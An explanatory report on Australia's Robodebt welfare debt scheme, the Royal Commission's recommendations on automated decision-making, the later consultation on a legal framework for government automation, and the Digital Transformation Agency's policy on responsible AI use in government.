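# How the Robodebt Royal Commission shaped Australian government rules on automated decisions and the Digital Transformation Agency's AI policy

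## The Robodebt scheme and the Royal Commission's findings on automation, 2015 to 2023

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt recovery scheme that the Australian government ran against current and former welfare recipients from 2015 to 2020. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which operated the payments agency Centrelink, compared the earnings people had reported to it with the earnings their employers had reported to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). A computer program turned the differences into debts, a great many of them false. The government stopped using the scheme's central calculation in November 2019 and closed the scheme the following June. After a change of government in 2022, a royal commission began under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. In its July 2023 report, the commission recommended that the federal government consider a common legal framework for automated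 decisions and a body to audit them (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

Automated decision-making (ADM) means using a computer program to make all or part of an administrative decision. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* uses the term for programs that make the final decision, recommend one to an official or help establish the facts. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, and Robodebt used none. It ran on business rules, which are "if this, then that" instructions that a program applies in the same way to every case. The lawyer Raymond Sun made this point in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, adding that the Commission's recommendations might still be relevant to AI regulation.

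### How the program produced a debt

By law, entitlement to income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the ATO's figures were annual totals. When a total did not match what someone had told Centrelink, DHS wrote to ask them to check the figure and supply payslips or bank statements online, sometimes for jobs as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. If the documents did not arrive, the program could use income averaging, which spread the annual total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings for each one.

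An example with simplified benefit rules shows how income averaging can produce a false debt. Someone earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then spends 13 fortnights on a benefit, truthfully reporting no earnings. The ATO figure for the year is $13,000, which averages to $500 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The benefit has a free area of $150 a fortnight (earnings that do not affect it) and falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that. The program therefore calculates $350 of excess income and a $175 overpayment for each benefit fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of $2,275, although the person owes nothing.

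The same calculation gives the right answer for a person on steady pay all year. The errors affect people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's pay had been regular, according to an Attorney-General's Department summary of the Commission's report, later released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Social Security Act 1991 also permits a form of averaging in a few defined circumstances. Under Robodebt, the average alone could serve as proof. DHS had reason to know this would work badly, because its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand.

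The law professor Terry Carney, who heard Robodebt appeals as a tribunal member, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) that the scheme was illegal because it used average income in place of actual fortnightly income and reversed the burden of proof. The government should have had to prove that a debt existed, but recipients had to disprove it with records that many had no reason to keep. An average is not evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight, so the decisions had no evidence to support them. A Federal Court order of November 2019 treated a debt decision of this kind as legally irrational.

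### From pilot to collapse

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the legislation, had warned in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The Commission concluded that the proposal was likely to mislead ministers who did not know the history. A pilot began in April 2015.

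The scheme then ran under three successive names and grew with each budget. According to a footnote in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), there were 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 in the phase that began early that year, and 247,459 in the phase that began in October 2018. Most people therefore received their letters after the start of 2017, by which time, in the Commission's view, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent.

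To catch bad decisions, Australia relies heavily on merits review, in which someone inside the agency or at a tribunal reconsiders a decision and can replace it with the correct or preferable one. This worked for individuals, but it did not stop the scheme. On 8 March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal held that income averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence for the calculation. DHS neither appealed nor changed the program. In August 2018 DSS received draft advice on the lawfulness of averaging from the law firm Clayton Utz, paid for it and never had it finalised. Ministers acted only after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and, in September 2019, the Solicitor-General had advised against the government's position. On 19 November 2019 they announced that DHS would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income.

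Published figures for the scheme's size differ because they count different things. Carney, citing the Commission's report, gives 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, and $1.751 billion that the government had to repay or write off. A further class action settlement in 2025, costing $548.5 million, took the total to $2.4 billion. *Accountability and justice*, which argued for a Royal Commission before one was set up, estimates $1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. Its smaller figures, 381,000 people and almost $752 million, cover those whom the government or its debt collectors pursued for repayment. Information Age's *Robodebt a massive failure of government automation* divides the money by outcome: $751 million repaid, $268 million in unpaid debts forgiven, and $744 million in claims dropped on debts that people had partly paid. The government's counts of reviews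 add up to about 1.15 million, but not every review ended in a debt. In the phase that began in 2017, about 48 per cent of people who got a first letter ended up with no debt.

The scheme also failed to save money. The budget projected savings of $4.772 billion, but the scheme saved about $406 million and cost about $971 million to build, run and unwind, a net loss of about $565 million.

### What the Commission found about automation

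The Commission devoted a chapter to automated decision-making. It called the system "extremely rigid", in a passage that appears in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The program kept applying its coded rules until a person changed them. A caseworker looking at the example above might ask about the 13 fortnights of benefit following a lost job, but Robodebt's rules had no step for doing so.

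Under DHS's earlier arrangements with the ATO, officers reviewed mismatches by hand before the department acted on them. Robodebt removed that review. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) describes this as shifting the work of checking the algorithm from Centrelink staff to the people accused of owing money. The change saved less labour than it appeared to, because so many recipients could not use the online system that DHS had to bring in large numbers of short-term and labour-hire workers to deal with their enquiries.

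People asked to do the checking lacked the means to do it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the letters did not identify why or how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, carried no contact number. People who do not know that a program has averaged their income cannot point out that the average is wrong. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* similarly concludes that, without the basis for the debt, people could not tell whether it was incorrect or unlawful and had great difficulty challenging it.

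These failings were familiar to administrative lawyers. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that advised the federal government on administrative law, published principles for automated assistance in decision-making, based on lawfulness, fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency. Over the nearly two decades that followed, no one was in a position to make DHS follow them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, the independent officer who investigates complaints about federal agencies, applied the principles to Robodebt in 2017 and found that DHS had planned poorly and had not clearly explained the system to recipients or staff. The Commission returned to those findings and went further on lawfulness, where the Ombudsman's published report had relied largely on the departments' assurances.

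The Commission concluded that Robodebt was a "massive systemic failure" that individuals could not stop by seeking review of their own debts. A tribunal could set aside individual debts while the program kept producing more. The Commission considered AI as well as systems that follow fixed rules, and warned that AI's speed and scale could make a future failure worse and its cause harder to find. It still thought automation could make services faster and more consistent "when done well".

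### The recommendations

Recommendation 17.1 is that the Commonwealth "should consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" for automation in government services. Three requirements then apply wherever an agency uses ADM:

- Anyone whom a decision affects should have "a clear path" to getting it reviewed.
- Departmental websites should disclose that the agency uses ADM, "explaining in plain language how the process works".
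- Agencies should make "business rules and algorithms" available, so as "to enable independent expert scrutiny".

In Recommendation 17.2, the Royal Commission said the Commonwealth should consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The audits would cover the technical aspects of automated decision-making and whether it is fair, avoids bias and is easy for clients to use.

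Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 both use the word "consider", and a government can carry out a recommendation to consider a law without passing one. In 17.1, however, "consider" applies only to the legal framework. The three requirements beneath it use "should" and do not depend on legislation, and 17.2 has no equivalent requirements.

Three other recommendations were meant to repair the institutions that had failed to stop the scheme. Recommendation 20.5 was to reinstate the Administrative Review Council, which an earlier government had defunded, or to create a similar body, perhaps with a particular role in reviewing how agencies make decisions. Recommendations 21.1 and 21.2 concerned the Ombudsman, whom DSS had misled in 2017 by withholding its 2014 legal advice. Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's resulting report to defend the scheme. The Commission wanted agency heads and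 public servants to have a statutory duty to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman. It also wanted the Ombudsman to have an information-gathering power equivalent to one the Auditor-General holds, so that investigators would not have to rely on agencies to search their own files.

### The government's response

The government responded in November 2023. The Commission's list has 57 entries, which the government counted as 56 recommendations and one closing observation. It accepted all 56 recommendations outright or in principle but rejected the closing observation. In that observation, Holmes had called for the repeal of section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts Cabinet documents from release. The rejection was substantial, given how the 2015 proposal had reached Cabinet. The government argued that ministers and officials must be able to give Cabinet frank advice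 in confidence.

The government accepted recommendation 17.1 in full and promised that it "will consider opportunities for legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" in which automation would operate "ethically, without bias and with appropriate safeguards". It undertook to consider review pathways and transparency about how automated processes work, both for the people affected and for independent scrutiny. The reply does not mention business rules and algorithms, which the Commission had specifically said should be opened to scrutiny. Elsewhere, the reply makes a firmer commitment, stating that the government "has committed to developing a comprehensive and consistent legal framework". It also cites new disclosure duties for automated decision-making that uses personal information. These duties are weak evidence of the Commission's influence because the government had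 already agreed to them in September 2023, in response to a separate review of the Privacy Act.

The government also accepted recommendation 17.2, saying it would "ensure there is appropriate oversight of the use of automation in service delivery" and would consider a new or expanded body with audit powers. It said it would look further at the governance of ADM within its existing work on governing AI across all departments, which is the most direct link in the response between Robodebt and the later AI policy. The reply to neither recommendation names the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which would write that policy. The response does mention the DTA under a recommendation about budget assumptions, where its role is to help agencies measure the benefits of technology spending. The government separately promised to keep applying its Digital Service Standard.

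A year later, little progress had been made on these points. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (November 2024) lists recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 as "Ongoing". It gives 20.5 the same status, although the government planned to re-establish the Administrative Review Council through the legislation replacing the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The two Ombudsman recommendations, which needed legislative amendments, were also ongoing. The update lists many of the changes to Cabinet procedure, legal practice and staff training as "Implemented". The next step on the legal framework was a consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*.

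### Whether technology was the cause

Some scholars think it is a mistake to focus on automation when explaining Robodebt. Paul Henman argued in a 2025 article, which Carney cites, that Robodebt was "not a techno-failure". Henman blamed an "overly responsive" public service culture, using the label "useful idiots". Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, similarly said that the machine did not fail and that people misjudged what it could do.

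The Commission's own evidence gives this argument a good deal of support. The program did what its designers intended. Officials had legal advice against the method and figures showing its inaccuracy before the first letter went out, and some of them hid the advice. Later findings also support the argument. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* names them as Mark Withnell, a former DHS official, and Serena Wilson, a former DSS official. It notes that the NACC made no corruption finding against Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

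Automation, rather than culture, explains the scheme's volume. Centrelink had averaged incomes before, but in small numbers and with a person checking the file. Automation let the same department apply the method to hundreds of thousands of people without that check, which turned an occasional shortcut into a billion-dollar liability. The two explanations also call for different remedies. An auditor of algorithms could have found the averaging rule quickly, and publishing the business rules would have shown welfare lawyers what the Cabinet proposal left out. DHS might not have stopped even then. Carney doubts that the later reforms reach the structural sources of such harm. DHS's conduct supports that doubt, since it went on using averaging for 32 months after the tribunal ruled it unlawful in March 2017.

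## The search for a common legal framework, 2024 to 2025

The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a legal framework for automation from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. Its officials had found 46 pieces of primary legislation that let computer programs make official decisions, in fields including welfare, migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Parliament had added the provisions one at a time over more than two decades, and they follow no common pattern.

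Some statutory provisions authorising automated decisions apply to a "computer program", others to "electronic means" or "methods (including technologies)". Some cover a few specified decisions, while others cover every decision under an Act, or any administrative step an official might take. Only some include safeguards.

### Two ways to authorise a computer

Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 gives the head of the department a bare power to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Parliament inserted it in 2001 through an amending Act on debt recovery, and it was in force throughout Robodebt. It did not require anyone to check whether an officer could lawfully have made the same decision on the same evidence.

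As an example of a law with more complete safeguards, the department chose the Telecommunications Amendment (SMS Sender ID Register) Act 2024, which set up a register of the sender names that appear on text messages. The main provisions appear in AFDO's *Use of automated decision-making (ADM) by government* (2025), a submission from the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations. The chair of the communications regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), may arrange for programs to take administrative action, and must then:

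- take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what ACMA could validly do itself;
- publish a statement that the arrangement exists and which provisions it covers;
- report each year how many of the program's decisions ACMA replaced, and what kinds of decision the program got wrong.

When ACMA replaces a decision, it has 14 days to notify the business or person concerned in writing, with a statement of their review rights.

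Under a law like this, a named official would have had to ask whether Robodebt's debts were valid, and the yearly figures might have exposed the scale of the errors. The published statement would have helped less, because people would have learned from it that a program was making decisions under a certain section, but not that the program was averaging their income.

AFDO considered these provisions insufficient because overseeing a program does not mean taking responsibility for the consequences of its decisions. The Act does treat the program's decisions as ACMA's own, which partly answers this objection. The consumer body ACCAN took a more favourable view in its submission, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), and asked the department to consider the Act's accountability measures.

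### Decisions or all administrative action

A framework also has to define what it applies to. Australian courts generally use "decision" for the final, operative step, not for conclusions an official reaches along the way. "Administrative action" is wider and includes opening an investigation or monitoring someone's conduct. In Robodebt, the data match and the first letter came before any decision that a person owed money. Safeguards limited to decisions might therefore have applied only once the debt existed.

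The department saw that a framework covering all administrative action would apply to most of what government does to people, but it was concerned that agencies would also bear costs for steps that affect nobody's rights. It also described a difficult case between human and automated decisions, in which a program recommends a decision and an officer signs it with little or no analysis. The officer formally makes the decision, but the department thought automation with so much influence might need the same safeguards as full automation.

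In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a majority of the Full Federal Court held that an automated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no mental process of deliberation lay behind it. On that reasoning, the more fully an agency automates a decision, the harder it becomes to challenge in court. In a January 2025 submission that discussed the case, the Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, asked for an amendment to the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 to make clear that automation does not count against something being a decision.

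### Safeguards from design to review

Robodebt showed that an unlawful program can do considerable harm before a tribunal or court stops it. The Attorney-General's Department therefore set out options for every stage of a decision. Most of these options would place duties on agencies even if nobody complained.

Before launching a system, an agency might have to assess the risks, including legal errors, bias and threats to privacy or human rights. Agency heads already have a general duty to manage risk, so the department wanted to avoid duplicating it. A risk assessment depends on candour, which the 2015 Robodebt proposal to Cabinet lacked.

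Agencies could also publish general information about their use of automation, report statistics on it, or release the business rules themselves, as the Royal Commission had recommended. The department had reservations about releasing full rules because fraudsters could shape their claims to fit them, hackers might learn something useful, and suppliers could lose trade secrets. It was also concerned that most people would not understand raw code and that some AI systems have no written rules to publish. One alternative was to publish the rules or principles behind an algorithm without the algorithm itself.

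The department noted that most agencies already had to publish operational information under the Freedom of Information Act 1982. Compliance looks poor. The Law Council of Australia's *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) cites an October 2025 review by the federal information commissioner's office, which found that 74 per cent of agencies with authority to automate decisions had not disclosed their use of automation in their operational information.

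Once a system was running, agencies might have to arrange regular internal and external audits, keep good records and update the program when the law changed, which could mean altering a few fields or rewriting large sets of business rules. In August 2025, the Ombudsman reported on an example of what happens without such updates, in which automatic decisions cancelled job seekers' income support without considering their circumstances, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*. The notice's title refers to a system that stayed the same after the law changed.

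For individual decisions, a program could refer a case to an officer when the facts did not fit its rules. A stricter version would let programs decide only in a person's favour and send every potentially adverse decision to an officer. The department objected that, where the law leaves no discretion, the officer would reach the same result more slowly and at greater cost. Every Robodebt debt was an adverse decision, so this rule would have put an officer back into every case, but that would have helped only if the officer was free to reject the averaged income figure.

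Officials could also have a power to replace a program's wrong decision with their own. The department considered three versions of this power:

- replacing an incorrect decision with the only correct one, where the law allows a single answer;
- replacing an undesirable decision with a preferable one, where the law leaves a choice;
- replacing a decision only in certain cases, such as when the new one is better for the person.

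Setting rules for correcting decisions meant weighing fairness against finality. Existing laws differ on whether a corrected decision takes effect from an earlier date, and most do not require an agency to replace a decision after finding an error. The department suggested requiring agencies to consider replacing the decision, but an agency could meet that requirement and still leave a known error in place.

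People might also receive written notice that a program had helped to decide their case. The department worried about "notification fatigue", in which people receive so many notices about minor matters that they stop paying attention. A new right to reasons for government decisions could duplicate the one that legislation already gives Australians for many reviewable decisions, although they have no general common law right to reasons.

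The last safeguard was merits review. An automated decision could carry a right to both internal and external review, a right to external review alone, or a right to external review only if a human's decision would have carried one. Any of these would have to fit around existing review schemes. More review rights alone would not have prevented Robodebt, since recipients could already appeal.

Recommendation 17.2 was for a body to monitor and audit automation. The department said that work on the framework would inform the government's consideration of this recommendation, but none of the paper's nine questions was about who should oversee the agencies.

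### The Ombudsman's guide

Much of this was already standard advice. The consultation paper relies heavily on the Commonwealth Ombudsman's Better Practice Guide, which it dates in different places to 2019, 2020 and 2024. A cross-agency group first published the guide in February 2007, and the Ombudsman's office helped produce an updated edition in 2019. The current edition, *Automated Decision Making* (March 2025), appeared two months after the consultation closed. The Ombudsman prepared it with the information commissioner's office and the Attorney-General's Department.

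Under the guide, agencies should first identify the legal authority for a decision and, separately, the authority to automate it. If the decision involves discretion, they should get independent external legal advice before automating the discretionary part. Lawyers, policy staff, technical experts and service staff should work on the design together, and the agency should assess the risks and the effects on privacy.

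The guide's advice on business rules is the most relevant to Robodebt. It says each rule should cite its source, such as a section of the Act, so that someone can check the program against the law. Robodebt's designers could not honestly have cited such a source for most uses of income averaging. The guide also recommends keeping old versions of the rules for backdated decisions and testing the system after every change.

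Each decision should leave an audit trail that users cannot alter. People should get reasons in plain English, not just a printout of the result. Agencies should monitor complaints. Before launch, they should also plan how they would find and correct errors on a large scale, if necessary by suspending decisions or waiving debts.

The guide is voluntary. It describes its checklist items as "not mandatory", and under the Australian Government Architecture, a federal catalogue of digital guidance, agencies "are encouraged to apply" it. Agencies must still meet any duties the guide restates from the Privacy Act or other statutes, because those statutes bind them. Robodebt had already shown the weakness of voluntary advice, since DHS built the scheme eight years after the guide first appeared.

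### What the Ombudsman wanted in the law

In his January 2025 submission, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, asked for stricter rules than those in his office's guide. He wanted the law to prohibit computer programs from making any discretionary decisions. He had considered an exception for agencies that could guarantee compliance with administrative law, but doubted that any agency could give a meaningful and binding guarantee, or promise prompt and full repair if the system failed.

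Anderson also wanted the safeguards to apply broadly. If they depended on whether an action directly affected someone's rights, an agency could avoid them by interpreting that test narrowly or misapplying it. He agreed that human intervention was among the best protections, but warned that a "human in the loop" could be deceptive, because an officer who trusts the system or has no practical way to examine it may approve whatever it produces.

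He rejected several of the department's worries about notices and explanations. He did not accept that the risk of too many notices justified leaving out a duty to notify, or that complexity excused an agency from giving reasons. He suggested that the law could prohibit systems whose decisions nobody could explain. In his view, a useful explanation would describe the inputs accurately and the rules in simplified form, without all the technical detail.

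Anderson gave two state cases to show that freedom of information law can fail when an agency uses a supplier's software. One concerned a behavioural interview program in Victoria, and the other a program that calculated rental subsidies in New South Wales. In each, the applicant could not get information about how the program worked, because the agency did not "hold" it and the law did not cover the private supplier. Anderson accepted that some business rules might have to stay confidential, as long as auditors or an independent body could examine them.

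He also objected to the delay on recommendation 17.2 because he considered external oversight itself a safeguard that belonged in the framework from the start.

### Where the other submissions disagreed

Lawyers and researchers agreed in their submissions that the law should be consistent, but differed on how to achieve this. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession nationally, made its submission on 24 January 2025 and listed its recommendations again in 2026. It wanted an audit of all current and planned uses of AI and automation in administrative decisions, and standard wording, with conditions, in every Act that authorises automation. An agency would have to assess whether a system was suitable before using it, publish that assessment, notify people when automation played a significant part, and be able to produce reasons that a court or tribunal could review.

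HTI's framework would cover any decision that had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and in which automation was a material factor. It would also cover administrative actions that could affect human rights systematically, such as risk scoring that leads officials to open investigations. It would not cover a tool for timetabling hearings. This scope is narrower than Anderson wanted, and it depends on agencies judging the effects of their own systems, which he thought they sometimes struggled to do.

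HTI was also the most direct about Robodebt's reversed burden of proof. It proposed that people should not be responsible for errors that an automated system materially caused, and that agencies should have to tell everyone affected by such an error. Under the second rule, DHS would have had to contact other recipients after finding a fault, instead of waiting for each to appeal.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether safeguards should vary with risk. The Australian Federation of Disability Organisations (AFDO) opposed any exemptions. It accepted that checks before launch might vary, as they do in Canada, but wanted the same rules on notice, consent, testing, appeals and accountability for every system. It also argued that programs should not make decisions with legal consequences on their own. In its *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025),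 the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents the technology industry, recommended excluding low-risk uses from the full framework and giving agencies flexibility over notices. The AIIA also preferred audits to publishing algorithms, while AFDO wanted the government to release the source code of any system it owned.

The case for risk tiers is strongest for routine steps that are easy to reverse. Robodebt shows why they are hard to rely on for welfare payments, because a calculation can look like routine arithmetic and still produce hundreds of thousands of false debts. A risk rating based on how simple the technology is would have missed this. The Law Society of New South Wales, which contributed to the Law Council's submission, proposed scaling transparency to a system's purpose instead of the type of technology it uses. It also wanted a right to internal and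 external review of all automated decisions, whereas HTI would guarantee merits review only where a human's decision would have been reviewable.

Proposals for enforcement differed too. HTI wanted a mandatory assessment with independent approval before an agency adopted a system, modelled on a review committee in New South Wales. It also proposed an AI Commissioner to advise and coordinate, and more resources for existing oversight bodies to enforce the law. The Law Society suggested central oversight by an independent regulator such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The Law Society's proposal is closer to recommendation 17.2, but HTI's approval process would have the advantage of stopping a bad system before it issued any decisions.

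### The August 2025 summary

In August 2025, the Attorney-General's Department published the results of its consultation in *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, a three-page summary. The department had received 41 public submissions and 20 survey responses, and had held eight roundtables and three bilateral discussions.

The survey is weak evidence of public opinion because it had only 20 respondents, all of whom chose to take part. Four lived in Canberra and only one in New South Wales, the most populous state. Eighteen respondents thought it very important to be able to ask for a review of an automated decision, and 17 said the same about having a person who could fix an error. Ten wanted stricter rules for automated systems than for people, eight wanted the same rules, and nobody wanted looser ones.

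The charts also show 65 per cent in favour of rules that vary with the type of decision and 25 per cent in favour of uniform rules. The department's plain-text version gives 35 per cent instead of 65, apparently by mistake, since its percentages for that question add up to only 70. On a separate question, 55 per cent wanted agencies to be able to adapt the rules to their own or the public's needs, and 35 per cent wanted the same rules for every agency.

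The written submissions and meetings deserve more weight because they contain arguments and detailed proposals. The summary reduces them to themes that nearly everyone could support, such as clear explanations, limited exemptions, human intervention and regular auditing. It does not settle whether to prohibit automated discretionary decisions or how much safeguards should vary with risk, and it does not mention an independent audit body. The department said only that it was considering the feedback as it developed the framework. In July 2026 the Law Council was still calling for a binding framework.

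Agencies that want new powers to automate face more checks. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts the government's bills, and its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells agencies to consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a provision that lets a program make decisions. The provision must make a named office-holder or body responsible for those decisions, and OPC expects it to include transparency requirements and safeguards. The note is drafting guidance, not official policy, and it does not amend older provisions such as section 6A, which the department had left in operation while it worked on the framework.

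## What the Digital Transformation Agency's AI policy requires, 2024 to 2025

While the Attorney-General's Department was still asking how a law on automated decisions might work, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) already had mandatory rules on a narrower subject, artificial intelligence. Version 1.1 of its policy took effect on 1 September 2024. Version 2.0 of the DTA's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), the current version, replaced it on 15 December 2025 and puts many more duties on agencies.

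### Version 1.1 and the first transparency statements

Under version 1.1 of the policy, each agency had to appoint accountable officials to put the policy into effect, and had to publish an AI transparency statement by 28 February 2025. The officials also had to tell the DTA about any new high-risk use of AI. Under the DTA's *Standard for accountable officials*, agencies could decide whether to make these officials responsible for the AI systems as well. Joseph Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* that the policy strongly recommended staff training but did not require it.

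A transparency statement describes in general terms how an agency uses and governs AI. It does not have to list individual systems, so an agency can comply and still tell people very little. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair searched for these statements in August 2025 and collected 110 for *AI Transparency in Practice* (2026). Nineteen repeated or paraphrased the DTA's instructions without giving substantive information. Fourteen did not address human oversight, and seven of those came from agencies that were using AI.

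The DTA regarded 92 agencies as bound by the policy and compliant. The researchers found another 30 bodies that the policy might cover, but could find no transparency statements for them. According to a note on the DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, the DTA could not contact a small number of agencies about the duty to publish one until 26 March 2025, almost four weeks after the deadline.

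### What version 2.0 added

Version 1.1 dealt mostly with agencies as a whole. Version 2.0 adds duties for each "use case", meaning a specific application of an AI system to some task. The main deadlines come from the DTA's *Strategy and oversight*, the DTA's *Preparedness and operations* and the DTA's *AI use case impact assessment*:

- By 15 June 2026, each agency had to have a strategic position on adopting AI and explain it to staff.
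- By 15 December 2026, it must have an accountable owner for every use in scope, an internal register of those uses, compulsory training for all staff, a process for AI incidents, and ways for staff and the public to report safety concerns. It must also have begun assessing new uses.
- By 30 April 2027, it must have dealt with any existing uses that it has not yet assessed.

An AI use is in scope if it meets any of five criteria in the DTA's appendices (*Appendix A* onward). Four cover AI that could cause more than insignificant harm, materially influence an administrative decision, reach or significantly affect the public without human review, or handle personal or classified information. The fifth covers any use that the DTA declares to carry elevated risk. The policy does not cover incidental uses, such as a grammar checker.

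For each use in scope, the agency must start an impact assessment at the design stage and finish it before launch. It must then monitor the system and update the assessment after any material change. If the risk is high before the agency adds safeguards, a board or senior executive must oversee the use and review it at least once a year.

The agency must also notify the DTA of a high-risk use, but only once it has decided to go ahead. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* says the notice "is not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case". Agencies send their registers to the DTA every six months but do not have to publish them.

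Much of this was unfinished at the start of 2026. DSS, one of the departments behind Robodebt, updated its transparency statement in January. A machine-written summary in the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* lists most of the department's items under the DTA's policy as "In development", with due dates running to December. The department also promised that a person would check every AI output before anyone acted on it.

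### Who must comply, and what happens if they don't

The policy binds all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. Corporate entities, which have their own legal personality, are encouraged but not required to follow it. The DTA's *Implementation* (2025) exempts the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, although they may adopt parts of the policy. The exemption covers the Department of Home Affairs and the federal police only for their intelligence work, and it does not cover welfare agencies.

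An agency that ignores the policy faces no penalty under it. Weatherall and colleagues doubt that a court would grant a remedy either, because Australian judges have traditionally been reluctant to do so when an agency breaches a policy rather than a statute. People can still challenge a decision on ordinary legal grounds, such as a lack of evidence, but the agency's failure to complete an impact assessment would probably not be one of them.

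### Changes during 2026

In 2026 the DTA left the policy at version 2.0 but revised what agencies must put in their transparency statements. Weatherall and colleagues had recommended that agencies report separately on whether the public interacts with their AI, whether it significantly affects people, and whether it makes decisions with no human involved. The current standard includes the first two questions but omits the one about decisions with no human involved, which is the closest to Robodebt.

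The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) previously required AI transparency statements to cover compliance with applicable legislation and regulation. The current list of minimum contents no longer includes this item, even though the researchers had wanted agencies to say more about the laws they had considered. A more useful change for the public is the DTA's central list of links, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, which did not exist when the researchers began their search.

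On 22 June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an AI Review Committee. It will advise on AI uses that remain high-risk after safeguards are applied, and on others that agencies consider highly sensitive, novel or complex. It can also examine an agency's response to a serious incident once that response is over. The DTA's *About the AI Review Committee* describes the committee's advice as non-binding.

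The federal AI oversight committee's members come from inside the public service, and it is planned to be fully operational by late 2026, according to iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee*. The committee and the DTA's other work on AI governance share $7.7 million in funding over four years, according to a Department of Finance (2026) briefing.

### Completing an impact assessment

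The impact assessment tool is a form in 12 parts, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) follows the same order. An agency may use its own process instead if it includes everything in the tool and rates risks at least as strictly.

The assessing officer begins by describing the use and recording which scope criteria it meets. If AI will automate a decision under an Act, the officer has to consider legal authority. The DTA advises that such automation generally needs express authority in legislation and that the agency should get legal advice. The officer then sets out the problem, any way of solving it without AI, and the expected benefits.

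The next step is to rate eight risks by likelihood and consequence. They cover access to services, discrimination, stereotyping, harm, privacy, two kinds of security risk, and the government's reputation. The highest rating becomes the rating for the whole use. Unlawful decisions are not a separate category, although several descriptions of serious harm mention legal consequences. If all eight ratings are low, the officer can recommend ending the assessment there. Otherwise the agency must complete the full assessment, redesign the use until the risks are low, or abandon it.

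In the full assessment, the officer explains why the data suits the purpose, how the agency will test the system and what results would be good enough. The DTA suggests designs that make staff think before accepting an output, such as offering several options instead of one. Operators should know when to override the system, and the agency should be able to switch it off quickly. The officer also considers whether the person making the decision will have enough information to supervise the AI and keep the final say where the law requires judgement.

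Agencies have more freedom under the transparency questions. They should consider publishing the system's purpose, an overview of how it works and its risks, but may hold back details that could help fraudsters or reveal trade secrets. For individual decisions, they should be able to explain the result to people without technical knowledge, which may require access to the inputs and the logic behind a particular output.

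In its guidance on contestability, the DTA advises agencies to notify people when AI has materially influenced an action that has a legal or significant effect on them, and to explain how to seek review. "Materially influenced" includes cases where AI recommends a decision and an officer makes it, which had concerned the Attorney-General's Department in its consultation. People should have a timely chance to challenge the action, and someone at the agency should be able to answer questions about it in a court or tribunal. The guidance nearly always uses "should" for these steps, so an agency can complete the mandatory assessment without giving anyone a new right.

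In the last part, the officer records whether the agency has obtained legal advice. The officer gives only the subject of the advice, because including the advice itself could waive legal privilege. This precaution is sensible, but it means an outside reviewer could see the same entry whether the advice was favourable or warned that the scheme was unlawful.

### Would the policy have covered Robodebt?

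Agencies must use the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Robodebt's program followed steps that people had already written, so it did not infer how to generate its outputs.

The definition is about inferring how to produce an output, and Robodebt's designers had fixed that in advance. Income averaging therefore does not meet it, although guessing fortnightly pay from an annual total could be called an inference. For harder cases, such as programs that reason through large sets of human-written rules, the DTA only refers agencies to the OECD's explanatory material.

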